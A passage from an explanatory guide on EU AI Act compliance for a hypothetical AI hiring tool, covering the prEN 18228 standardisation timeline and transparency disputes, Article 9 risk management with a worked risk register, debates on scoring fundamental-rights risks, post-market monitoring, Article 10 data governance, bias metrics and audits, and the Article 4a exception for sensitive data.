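DIN, the German standards body, put prEN 18228 out for comment again from September to November 2026, for reasons that are unclear. JTC 21 may have changed the draft so much after the first round that the national bodies needed to see it again, in which case publication would probably be delayed until well into 2027. Or DIN may only have issued a corrected German text, which would cause little delay. Either way, a company that built its risk process on an earlier draft should check that process against the autumn version.

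#### Whether the rest can arrive in time

EN 18286 is the only precedent so far for how long the last stages take. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises a Commission page. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard 255 days later, and the Commission cited it 94 days after that. At the same pace, a draft that entered enquiry in mid-December 2026 would be cited at the end of November 2027. The rules begin to apply to the hiring tool a few days later, so the company would have almost no time to adapt its tests to the final text. One precedent is weak evidence, and a draft that needs heavy revision would take longer.

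The Commission's request, M/613, expires earlier, on 28 February 2027. At the pace of EN 18286, a draft had to enter enquiry by mid-June 2026 for CEN and CENELEC to adopt it by then. EU law defines a harmonised standard as one that a standards body adopts on the basis of a Commission request, so a standard adopted after the request expires could face a challenge to its status. The Commission can avoid this by extending or replacing the request, as it did in 2025.

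CMS advised its clients in November 2025 to focus on work that will stay useful whatever the final standards contain, such as data governance, risk management and bias testing. That advice still looks right, because the hiring company will need a set of expert-marked applications under any plausible standard, but it can decide the layout of its test report later.

### Objections to the process

CMS reports that several members of JTC 21 warned that the October 2025 shortcut would have serious unintended consequences. Critics argued that involving fewer people in drafting and shortening the steps weakens the "core principle of consensus". CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as exceptional and temporary. Every draft still goes to its working group and then to a public enquiry, and the boards consulted organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests before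 deciding.

This addresses access better than consensus. Anyone can still comment at the enquiry, but if the national bodies vote yes and the draft skips the Formal Vote, even a correct and important comment has to wait for the next edition. The Commission could then cite a standard that the committee already knows has a fault, and providers would build their systems around that standard. The remaining safeguard is that the Commission can refuse to cite the standard after assessing it, but then nobody would have a standard to rely on.

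#### Industry's weight in the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards, and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients.

In its reply, the European Commission defends industry's role, arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

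The figure does not settle the argument, because the Commission acknowledges in the same reply that it holds no official statistics and that the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations. "Independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies, and the complainant wanted such ties disclosed. A headcount is also a poor guide to who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting.

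Some groups with less money hold influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps fund such organisations, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, but this money has to cover all their work on standards. The environmental coalition ECOS also receives EU money, and the Commission says it seems to monitor the AI work without taking an active part in technical discussions.

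#### Paying to read the standards

National standards bodies sell European standards, and CEN and CENELEC hold rights in the text that experts contribute. A small provider may therefore have to buy several documents before it can tell whether they help.

The EU's Court of Justice loosened this arrangement in March 2024, in a case that the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know brought against the Commission. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing cited standards because they have legal effects and form part of EU law. M/613 states that people may request the AI standards under the EU's law on access to documents, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Anyone should therefore be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286.

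In the Commission's view, the ruling does not cover drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. This leaves providers worst off when they are planning, because nearly all the standards they need are still drafts, and the public can comment on drafts only while an enquiry is open.

#### Closed meetings and the Ombudsman's findings

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected that JTC 21 publishes neither its minutes nor a list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed to the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, which includes transparency as a principle and which the chair recalls at the start of each meeting. The later reply to the Ombudsman quotes another part of that code, which bars participants from revealing the identity or affiliation of others without their consent when using information from a meeting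 that is not in the official minutes.

The Commission argued that the minutes, like the drafts, are not part of EU law, and that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully persuaded. In a letter of 30 April 2026, part of the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

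The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November and found no maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of the finished standards, and that it was working to bring in more civil society groups. But she encouraged it to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

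The secrecy also makes standards harder for providers to interpret. A lawyer can consult the recitals and legislative debates when a clause in a law is ambiguous, but the hiring company cannot look up why a committee chose the wording of a standard unless one of its experts attended the meetings.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, as Adach reported for the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). The Commission wants to speed up the system and give smaller companies a stronger voice, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late to affect the drafts in the table.

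## Risk management: Article 9

The Digital Omnibus left Article 9, on risk management, unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a cycle of finding risks, reducing them and judging what remains. Neither that page nor the draft European standard, prEN 18228, sets a measure of how much risk is acceptable.

### The steps of the cycle

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. For the hiring tool, most of these risks concern rights. For example, it may rank women or disabled people too low or show personal details to staff who do not need them. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect under-18s or other vulnerable groups, which matters if employers use the tool to choose apprentices.

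It then estimates and evaluates the risks, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A recruiter who ranks warehouse workers with a tool built for office jobs is misusing it, even without meaning any harm, and the provider should expect this. Under *Recital 65*, providers should not have to give the system additional training to handle foreseeable misuse, although the recital encourages this where necessary. The hiring company could therefore make the tool refuse warehouse vacancies instead of training it to rank warehouse workers.

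The third step is to evaluate any other risks that emerge from monitoring after sale. The fourth is to adopt measures against the risks.

In the fourth step, a provider should address the risks of misuse and those found through monitoring, as well as the risks of intended use, because Article 9(5)(a) calls for reducing the risks identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2. Article 9(2)(d), which sets out the step, is awkwardly drafted and mentions only measures against risks from intended use. Read literally, it means a provider would have to estimate the risks of misuse but not act on them.

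Measures can also work against each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how they interact. For example, to check whether the tool treats women fairly, the hiring company needs to know which applicants are women, and storing that information creates a privacy risk.

Testing is part of every round of the cycle. Under Article 9(6), its purpose is to help the provider choose the right measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider may also test in real-world conditions under Article 60, for instance in a trial with one employer before the tool goes on sale.

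### Design first, warnings last

Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it can't eliminate, it must, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training, taking account of what they are likely to know already.

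If the hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks, the design fix is to remove that input and retrain the model. A mitigation is to have recruiters also read some low-ranked applications. An information measure is a warning in the manual that the tool may undervalue people with career breaks. The warning only works if a busy recruiter reads it, remembers it and acts on it, though it is tempting to start there because it costs almost nothing.

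The Commission's original proposal was stricter about design, calling for risks to be reduced "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this test unworkable, especially if read narrowly. The final Act uses "technically feasible" instead and covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

After applying the controls, the provider has to judge the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole. The overall risk can be unacceptable even if the risk from each hazard is acceptable. A small disadvantage for women, another for older applicants and a third for people with foreign qualifications may each look tolerable, but a 58-year-old woman with a Brazilian degree could face all three.

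*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions that a provider of a hiring tool can answer in writing, including how it defines acceptable residual risk, why it accepts the risk that remains from each hazard, and how it decided which risks it could reasonably mitigate. The last answer deserves as much care as the others, because a provider that wrongly puts a risk outside Article 9 will not choose a control for it.

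### What the draft standard adds

prEN 18228 turns the article into a process with named documents and responsibilities. Its enquiry opened in May 2026. The autumn edition from the German standards body appears to be the same draft with a German translation, since DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists an English version for June and a German and English one for October. The draft is 71 pages long. Its free preview contains the introduction, scope, headings and many of the definitions, while the detailed requirements are in the paid text.

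According to CEN-CENELEC's preview, *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft is for providers of any size and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Its headings closely follow the Article 9 cycle. A provider writes a risk management plan, sets its criteria for acceptable risk, analyses and evaluates the risks, tests, applies controls in order of preference, and evaluates the remaining risk. It then reviews the whole process, collects information from use, and keeps the records in a risk management file.

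iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry with a longer extract, shows that the draft defines "harm" to include any interference with a fundamental right, whether or not the person suffers a loss or notices. If an employee of the hiring company reads applicants' files without permission, that alone is a harm. "Severity" measures the possible consequences of a hazard and, according to a note, need not be a number.

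The draft's scope requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Two companies could both follow the standard, one allowing a gap of 2 percentage points between men and women and the other a gap of 10. Since the limits can differ, "objective" is best read as meaning that an outsider can check whether the system meets the criterion and what evidence the company based it on.

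The catalogue still carries a Slovene summary of an earlier, more ambitious scope. That scope included methods for determining whether a set of measures would reduce risk to an acceptable level, and it also addressed people who use AI systems or are affected by them. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The version that went to enquiry is for providers, and its scope no longer includes those methods.

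It makes sense that the draft doesn't set levels of acceptable risk, because one number could hardly suit a hiring tool, an exam-marking system and software that reads X-rays. But the draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society", and a company is poorly placed to decide alone what society accepts, particularly when a stricter limit would delay its product. The draft's definitions partly address this by describing consultation as useful when defining the criteria for acceptable risk, and by allowing "proxies", such as charities or independent experts, to speak for the people affected. One annex covers objective evidence for the criteria and another covers criteria for interferences with rights, but both are informative, meaning they offer guidance and add no requirements.

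### How it differs from ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 14971

Many companies already manage risk under ISO 31000, the general international standard. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. For the hiring company, losing a big customer is a risk, but a rejected applicant's lost chance of a job counts only if it could hurt the company, for example through a lawsuit. prEN 18228 instead addresses risks to the applicant and excludes the management of risks faced by organisations.

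ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission rejected as a basis for Article 17, also centres on the organisation. Both standards remain useful for assigning responsibilities and scheduling reviews. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses them, along with ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk, to assess systems against Article 9 until prEN 18228 is final. A company that does the same should check who would be harmed by each risk in its existing register. If every entry describes harm only to the company, the register doesn't yet address Article 9.

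prEN 18228 most closely resembles ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. That standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), also excludes business risk, and its sentence about setting objective criteria without specifying acceptable risk levels is almost identical to the one in prEN 18228. The approach therefore has a long record in a field where mistakes can be fatal.

That record is less reassuring for rights than for physical injury. A maker of infusion pumps can look up how often earlier pumps failed and how badly patients were hurt, but the hiring company has little comparable data on how often ranking tools pass over qualified women. ISO 14971 also lets a manufacturer weigh a residual risk against the benefits of the intended use if the risk is unacceptable and further control isn't practicable, as *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) explains. No heading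 in prEN 18228 mentions such a step, although benefits may still influence the criteria. The omission makes sense for rights, because the patient who bears the risk of a medical device usually also gets the benefit, while a hiring tool saves the employer time and puts the risk on the applicant.

Article 9(10) lets providers that already manage risk under other EU laws combine that work with the risk management the AI Act requires. A manufacturer of AI-based medical devices, for example, can run a single process for both. Under a recital of the Omnibus, the Commission should publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do this.

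### One row of a risk register

A risk register is a table with one row for each risk. The row below covers the risk that the hiring tool passes over qualified women. Suppose that before its first test the company had set a second criterion, alongside the 60% minimum: the shortlisting rate of qualified women may be at most 5 percentage points below that of qualified men.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
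| Hazard | The model has learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. |
| Harm | No recruiter reads a qualified woman's application, and she loses the chance of a job because of her sex. |
| Severity | High, on a scale of low, medium, high and very high. She loses possible income and is unlikely to find out why, but can apply elsewhere. |
| Likelihood | One qualified woman in eight. At the men's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 180 of the 240 in the test, and it shortlisted 150. |
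| Acceptance criterion | The women's rate is at most 5 points below the men's. A gap of exactly 5 points passes. |
| Design control | Remove career breaks as an input and retrain on a broader set of applications. |
| Mitigation | For every vacancy, recruiters also read ten applications picked at random from below the cut-off. |
| Information and training | The instructions give both rates, and recruiters practise on qualified applicants whom the tool ranked too low. |
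| Test | Expert-marked applications that the developers have not seen, before every release. |
| Result | First test: 62.5% for women, 75.0% for men, a gap of 12.5 points. Fail. |
| Residual risk | Not acceptable. The release stays blocked until the retrained model passes on fresh applications. |
| Owner | The head of testing measures the gap. The managing director decides whether to accept the residual risk. |

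Even a pass would leave some risk, because at a gap of exactly 5 points, 12 of the 240 qualified women would still miss a place they would have had at the men's rate. The managing director has to accept that figure explicitly and give a reason. An authority could check a reason such as "Our recruiters' own gap was 7 points when they read the same applications by hand", but it could check "Five points is industry practice" only if the company could show whose practice it was.

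The company needs both criteria. If retraining reduced the share of qualified men the tool shortlisted to 65% and left the share of qualified women at 62.5%, the gap would fall to 2.5 points, but the tool would be no better at finding women. It would still fail the 60% minimum, because the lower end of the women's confidence interval would still be 56.4%. A tool that found 90% of qualified men and 70% of qualified women would meet the minimum but fail on the gap.

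Passing wouldn't protect the company or its customers from a discrimination claim either, because EU equality law contains no general 5-point allowance.

### Whether harm to a right can be scored

Many risk registers multiply a severity score by a probability score. The row above doesn't, and people disagree about whether risks to fundamental rights should be scored this way. The consumer body ANEC held a webinar in April 2025 on whether rights can be standardised at all. Its announcement, *How can AI standards deal with the risks to Fundamental Rights* (2025), noted that people involved in writing the standards had differing views.

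#### The critics' case

Lawyers traditionally treat a right as either respected or violated. An applicant whom an AI tool rejects because she is a woman has suffered discrimination, however rarely the tool does this. Scoring the risk to a right treats violation as a matter of degree, and setting a threshold makes some violations acceptable. A commentary on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes accepting residual risk as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights".

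Impacts on fundamental rights are also hard to measure, because privacy, dignity and equal treatment have no common unit. The Commission concluded in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act that these impacts could not be quantified, at least in money. Malgieri and Santos (2025) add in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* that existing assessment models rely on vague or circular terms such as "gravity" and "magnitude". Rating an impact's gravity does little to establish its severity, because the two words mean nearly the same thing.

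The multiplication is also doubtful as arithmetic, because the numbers are only ranks. Nothing shows that a harm at level 4 is four times as bad as one at level 1. With four levels for each factor, a very severe but rare harm gets the same score (4 × 1) as a trivial but constant one (1 × 4).

#### The defenders' reply

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall defend quantifying risk in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, but not by simple multiplication. Courts already grade interferences with rights when they decide whether a restriction is proportionate, and sometimes assign them a monetary value. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent outside the EU. Where a monetary value makes no sense, an assessor can still rank harms by seriousness.

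One proposal is to assess severity first and probability second. An assessor with limited resources would then estimate probabilities only for harms above a certain severity, and wouldn't dismiss a grave harm at the outset because it was unlikely. The proposal cites the same order in the Act, which bans some practices because of how badly they interfere with rights, without first requiring an estimate of how often the harm occurs.

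Malgieri and Santos also think that interferences can and should be measured, despite their criticism of existing methods. They see a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and propose several parameters in place of a single severity score. These cover objective effects, how people perceive them, and the consequences for individuals, groups and society. If most large employers in a city bought the hiring tool, a woman it undervalued could no longer simply "apply elsewhere". The parameters would bring out that consequence, which the single entry "High" does not show.

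*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds a balancing test to risk assessment. The assessor first estimates the risk from its likelihood and severity, then weighs the rights and interests involved, using the estimate as one input to the decision.

#### What a provider can take from the dispute

Some grading is unavoidable, because a company with forty risks in its register has to decide which to tackle first. The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, but the two can be combined without the misleading step of multiplying their scores. The hiring company can use severity to decide how strict its criterion and how thorough its test should be, then state the criterion in a meaningful unit, such as the percentage-point difference between men and women.

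It doesn't answer the critics' main point, that a tolerable average doesn't help the person whose right was violated. The definitions in prEN 18228 partly reflect this point by separating absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions. For an absolute right, such as the prohibition of torture, no score could make an interference acceptable.

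The defenders also acknowledge the danger of what they call "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever method gives the lowest risk. The probability of harm from the same tool can vary widely depending on which event the provider counts. In the hiring example, the probability that a given qualified woman loses a place because of the gap is 12.5%. If six qualified women apply for a vacancy and their cases are independent, the probability that at least one of them loses a place is 1 − 0.875⁶, or 55%. Over a year of vacancies, it is close to certain that at least one will.

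A provider can also keep its estimate of a harm's probability low by not looking for cases of it, since a harm nobody has recorded appears to have a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability in several ways, and note that a cautious assessor can use the upper end of the confidence interval.

### What monitoring after sale must feed back

The test before release used old applications, marked by experts who had time to read them carefully. Real applicants and recruiters may differ. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the data may come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.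 Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The results go back into the Article 9 cycle as the third step. For the hiring company, the monitoring plan might include the following.

| Information from use | What the company reconsiders |
|---|---|
| How many qualified women and men recruiters find among the randomly picked low-ranked applications | The likelihood in the register row, and whether the gap is still within 5 points |
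| The types of job for which employers use the tool | Foreseeable misuse, and whether the tool should refuse more kinds of vacancy |
| How far down the list recruiters read | The cut-off assumed in the test |
| Complaints from rejected applicants | Hazards that have no row in the register |
| Applicants' use of chatbots to write their CVs | Whether the model now rewards a writing style instead of qualifications |

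The random picks matter most because recruiters normally read only the applications at the top of the list, so nobody finds out whether the people further down were qualified. Without the picks, the monitoring data would contain no overlooked women, however many there were. The company also depends on employers to send it the results, so it should write that requirement into its contracts before the first sale.

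The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. If monitoring shows that the tool has unlawfully discriminated against women, the company may therefore have to report the discrimination to the authorities, as well as fix it and update the register.

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so it must be written before the tool goes on sale. The Commission must adopt guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start to apply to the hiring tool. The original Act would have made the template binding. The Omnibus removed the power to do this, and according to its recitals, the template is voluntary and providers should be free to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The hiring company can therefore write its plan now, without fear that a compulsory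 form will replace it, and compare it with the guidance once that is published.

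## Data governance and bias: Article 10

The hiring company's main remedy for its failed test is to retrain the model on a broader set of applications. Article 10 governs what that set must contain and how the company must manage it. The article also covers validation data, which developers use to tune a model, and test data, which they use to evaluate it. A system that involves no training, such as a hand-written scoring formula, has to meet the requirements only for its test data.

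### Checks and records for each duty

Paragraph 2 lists the practices a provider needs for managing data, paragraph 3 the qualities the data must have, and paragraph 4 the setting the data must suit. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides by Davenport (2025), the convenor of the JTC 21 working group on this article, goes through the wording point by point. The checks and records below are one way for the hiring company to comply.

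| Provision | Check | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a): design choices | A reviewer asks why the model needs each input and what it might stand in for, as career breaks can for sex. | List of inputs, with reasons, including the rejected ones |
| 10(2)(b): origin and original purpose | Staff trace a random sample of applications back to the employers that supplied them. | Source register with supplier, dates, country, original purpose and legal basis for reuse |
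| 10(2)(c): labelling and other preparation | Two recruiters mark the same 200 applications independently. | Labelling guide, agreement figures, log of cleaning steps |
| 10(2)(d): assumptions | Recruiters examine cases in which each assumption could fail. | List of assumptions, each with its result |
| 10(2)(e): availability, quantity and suitability | Before collecting data, a statistician calculates how many applications each group's test needs. | Sample size calculation |
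| 10(2)(f) and (g): bias | The testers compute the bias measures before and after every correction. | Bias report for each model version |
| 10(2)(h): gaps | The product manager compares the data with the planned uses, one type of job at a time. | Gap list with owner, remedy and deadline |
| 10(3): representativeness | An analyst compares the data with recent applicants by sex, age and type of job. | Dated comparison |
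| 10(3): errors and completeness | Staff compare a random sample with the original CVs. | Error rate for each field and group |
| 10(4): place and setting | The testers report results separately for each country and type of employer. | Results by country, list of approved markets |

The origin of data is easiest to record on the day the data arrive. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre et al., 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and found that, on popular hosting sites, licence information was missing in over 70% of cases and wrong in over 50%. The hiring company's register also needs to record a legal basis for each source, because applicants sent their CVs to an employer to get a job, and EU data protection law limits their reuse for a new purpose such as training a software firm's model.

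Measures of agreement between labellers should correct for chance. Suppose the two recruiters each mark 64 of the 200 applications as qualified, and give the same answer on 176, or 88%. Two people who each picked 64 at random would agree on about 56.5%. A common measure that corrects for this is Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the actual agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.565)/(1 − 0.565), or about 0.72. The Act sets no minimum score, and the 24 disagreements are more useful than the score. If most of them concern foreign degrees, the labelling guide needs a rule for foreign degrees.

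The riskiest assumption is usually about what a label means. If a company trains a hiring model to predict whom employers hired, it assumes that they hired the best applicants. Recruiters can test this by assessing 200 rejected applications without knowing they were rejected. If they find many qualified women among them, the label partly reflects past discrimination, and collecting more of the same data would reproduce it.

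A dataset can also match the population and still contain too few people from one group to test reliably how the tool treats them. Suppose 40 of the 640 qualified applicants in the test data are over 55, the same share as among real applicants, and the tool shortlists 70% of them. The 95% confidence interval then extends 14 percentage points either side of that rate. Narrowing this to 5 points either side takes about 323 qualified applicants over 55, so the company has to collect extra applications from this group.

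### What "to the best extent possible" changes

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", without qualification. No large dataset meets that standard. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets for images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and human reviewers checked them. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets and was at least 6% for the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

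In the final text, the data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". The provider now has to prove its effort rather than achieve a result that nobody could guarantee. The phrase does not apply to the other two requirements, that data be relevant and "sufficiently" representative. Whether data are sufficiently representative depends on the intended purpose, not on how hard the provider tried.

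To show that its data are free of errors "to the best extent possible", the company needs an error rate and an account of what it did about the errors. Even if staff check 300 random CVs and find no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1% (when no errors are found, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The company should also break the rate down by group. If its software mishandles career breaks and so misreads employment dates in 2% of men's CVs and 8% of women's, the average may look tolerable even though the errors fall mainly on women. It is hard to argue that data meet the standard if they contain errors the company knows about and could fix. Like "technically feasible" in Article 9, the phrase does not mention cost.

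### Three measures of bias

The example test data give two kinds of rate. The selection rate, *S*, is the share of all applicants whom the tool shortlists. The true positive rate, *T*, is the share of qualified applicants whom it shortlists. Three common measures follow from these rates, where *w* stands for women and *m* for men.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | *S*w / *S*m | 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73 |
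| Selection-rate difference | *S*m − *S*w | 30% − 22% = 8 points |
| Difference in true positive rate | *T*m − *T*w | 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 points |

The 95% interval for a difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, measured on *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, is approximately (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂). The selection rates are measured on 1,200 men and 800 women, which gives an interval of about 4 to 12 points. The true positive rates are measured on only the 400 qualified men and 240 qualified women, so the interval is wider, at about 5 to 20 points. The company's limit was a gap of 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

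Calculating the true positive rate also requires a judgement about who is qualified, which selection rates do not. That judgement comes entirely from the experts' marks, so if the experts undervalue women with career breaks, a tool that undervalues them in the same way will appear fair on this measure.

### Why the measures conflict

In the test data, the base rates, meaning the shares of each group who are qualified, are 33.3% for men and 30% for women. Suppose the company repairs the tool so that it treats women as it now treats men, shortlisting 75% of the qualified and 7.5% of the unqualified. It would then shortlist 180 qualified and 42 unqualified women, 222 in all, or 27.75% of the women. The men's selection rate would still be 30%, so the selection rates would differ even though both groups had the same true positive rate.

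The company could close the remaining gap by shortlisting 18 more women. If those 18 are unqualified, 75% of the women on the shortlist will be qualified, compared with 83.3% of the men. Recruiters might then learn to trust the tool's female candidates less.

Two mathematical results show that better engineering can't remove conflicts of this kind. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that when a tool sorts people into two classes with some mistakes, and base rates differ between groups, three quantities can't all be equal across the groups: the share of selected people who are qualified, the share of qualified people whom the tool misses, and the share of unqualified people whom it selects. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. If a score means the same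 probability in both groups, the average score of qualified people, of unqualified people, or of both will differ between the groups, unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

These proofs don't excuse every gap, though people sometimes use them that way. Here, different base rates account for 2.25 of the 8 points between the selection rates. The other 5.75 points come from the tool treating equally qualified people differently, which the company can work to reduce. The company can keep its limit on the true positive rate, but it should also report the selection rates, because they would show a problem that biased expert marks hide.

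### Why four-fifths is not a European threshold

Many bias-testing tools flag a selection-rate ratio below 0.8. This threshold comes from the "four-fifths rule" in guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. Even in the US, the threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still matter, and a larger one can be due to chance when the sample is small.

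Neither the AI Act nor EU equality law contains the figure. Under the EU's 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts one sex at a "particular disadvantage", unless the employer can objectively justify it by a legitimate aim pursued through appropriate and necessary means. Courts decide case by case. In the *Seymour-Smith* case of 1999, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal, a ratio of 0.89. The EU's Court of Justice did not think this gap was enough on its face, but held that a smaller disparity could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.85, used for years by hundreds of employers, could produce such a disparity.

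The ratio also gives odd results when selection rates are very low or very high. Rates of 2% and 3% give a ratio of 0.67, while rates of 73% and 90% give 0.81, although the first gap is 1 percentage point and the second is 17. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.73 would fail the American test, but passing that test would not be a defence in Europe.

### What audits of hiring models have found

Most published audits adapt a method that economists use to test human employers. Auditors change only the name on a CV, to suggest a different sex or ethnic group, and see whether the score changes.

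*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tests three language models that rank documents by similarity for bias, using more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of cases and women's names in 11.1%.

Later studies of chatbots found the opposite bias on sex, in favour of women. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial and open models on about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, and Black men scored lower. The paper estimates that, at a given cut-off, the effect would change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. *Auditing large language models for race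 & gender disparities* (Gaebler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered versions of real applications for teaching jobs in a large US school district. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this results from developers' attempts to correct bias after the main training.

A provider can't assume that any of these results apply to its own system, because the direction of the bias changed with the model and the task. All three studies also used American categories of race, which fit Europe poorly. The name test changes only the name, so it can't detect bias that comes from the rest of the CV. The hiring tool marks people down for career breaks, so it could give Anna and Andreas identical scores on identical CVs and still pass over qualified women. The company therefore needs both the name test and the comparison of real applicants.

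### Using sensitive data to find bias: Article 4a

To compare real applicants, the company has to know which group they belong to. EU data protection law allows organisations to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, only in exceptional cases. Sex and age are not special categories, so the company can test for bias against women with an ordinary legal basis. To test for bias related to disability or ethnic origin, it needs an exception. Guessing ethnic origin from a surname does not avoid this rule, because the Court of Justice has held that data which reveal such facts indirectly are protected too.

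Article 4a makes an exception for finding and correcting bias if all six of its conditions are met. The company might use this exception to check whether its tool undervalues disabled applicants.

| Condition | What the company does |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. | It first adds a disability to otherwise identical invented applications, and records what this test misses. |
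| (b) Technical limits prevent reuse, and security and privacy protection are state of the art, including pseudonymisation. | It replaces names with codes and keeps the health data in a store that only the bias-testing software can read. |
| (c) Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality. | It names two analysts and logs every access. |
| (d) No other party receives or can access the data. | It runs the test on its own servers and gives customers only totals. |
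| (e) Deletion follows once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first. | It sets a deletion date in advance and keeps only the results. |
| (f) The processing records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not do. | It writes the explanation before collecting anything. |

Condition (a) is a significant restriction. The company can use invented applications to test how the tool reacts to the word "disability", so it could not use real health data if that were the only concern. It can justify using real data if the likely harm comes from patterns it doesn't know how to invent, such as the career gaps and changes that follow a long illness.

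The Act does not define "other parties" in condition (d), so it is unclear whether the term covers a cloud company that stores the data or an independent auditor. Under condition (e), a company that retrains its system every quarter may have to delete the data after each correction and collect them again for the next check.

#### What changed from Article 10(5)

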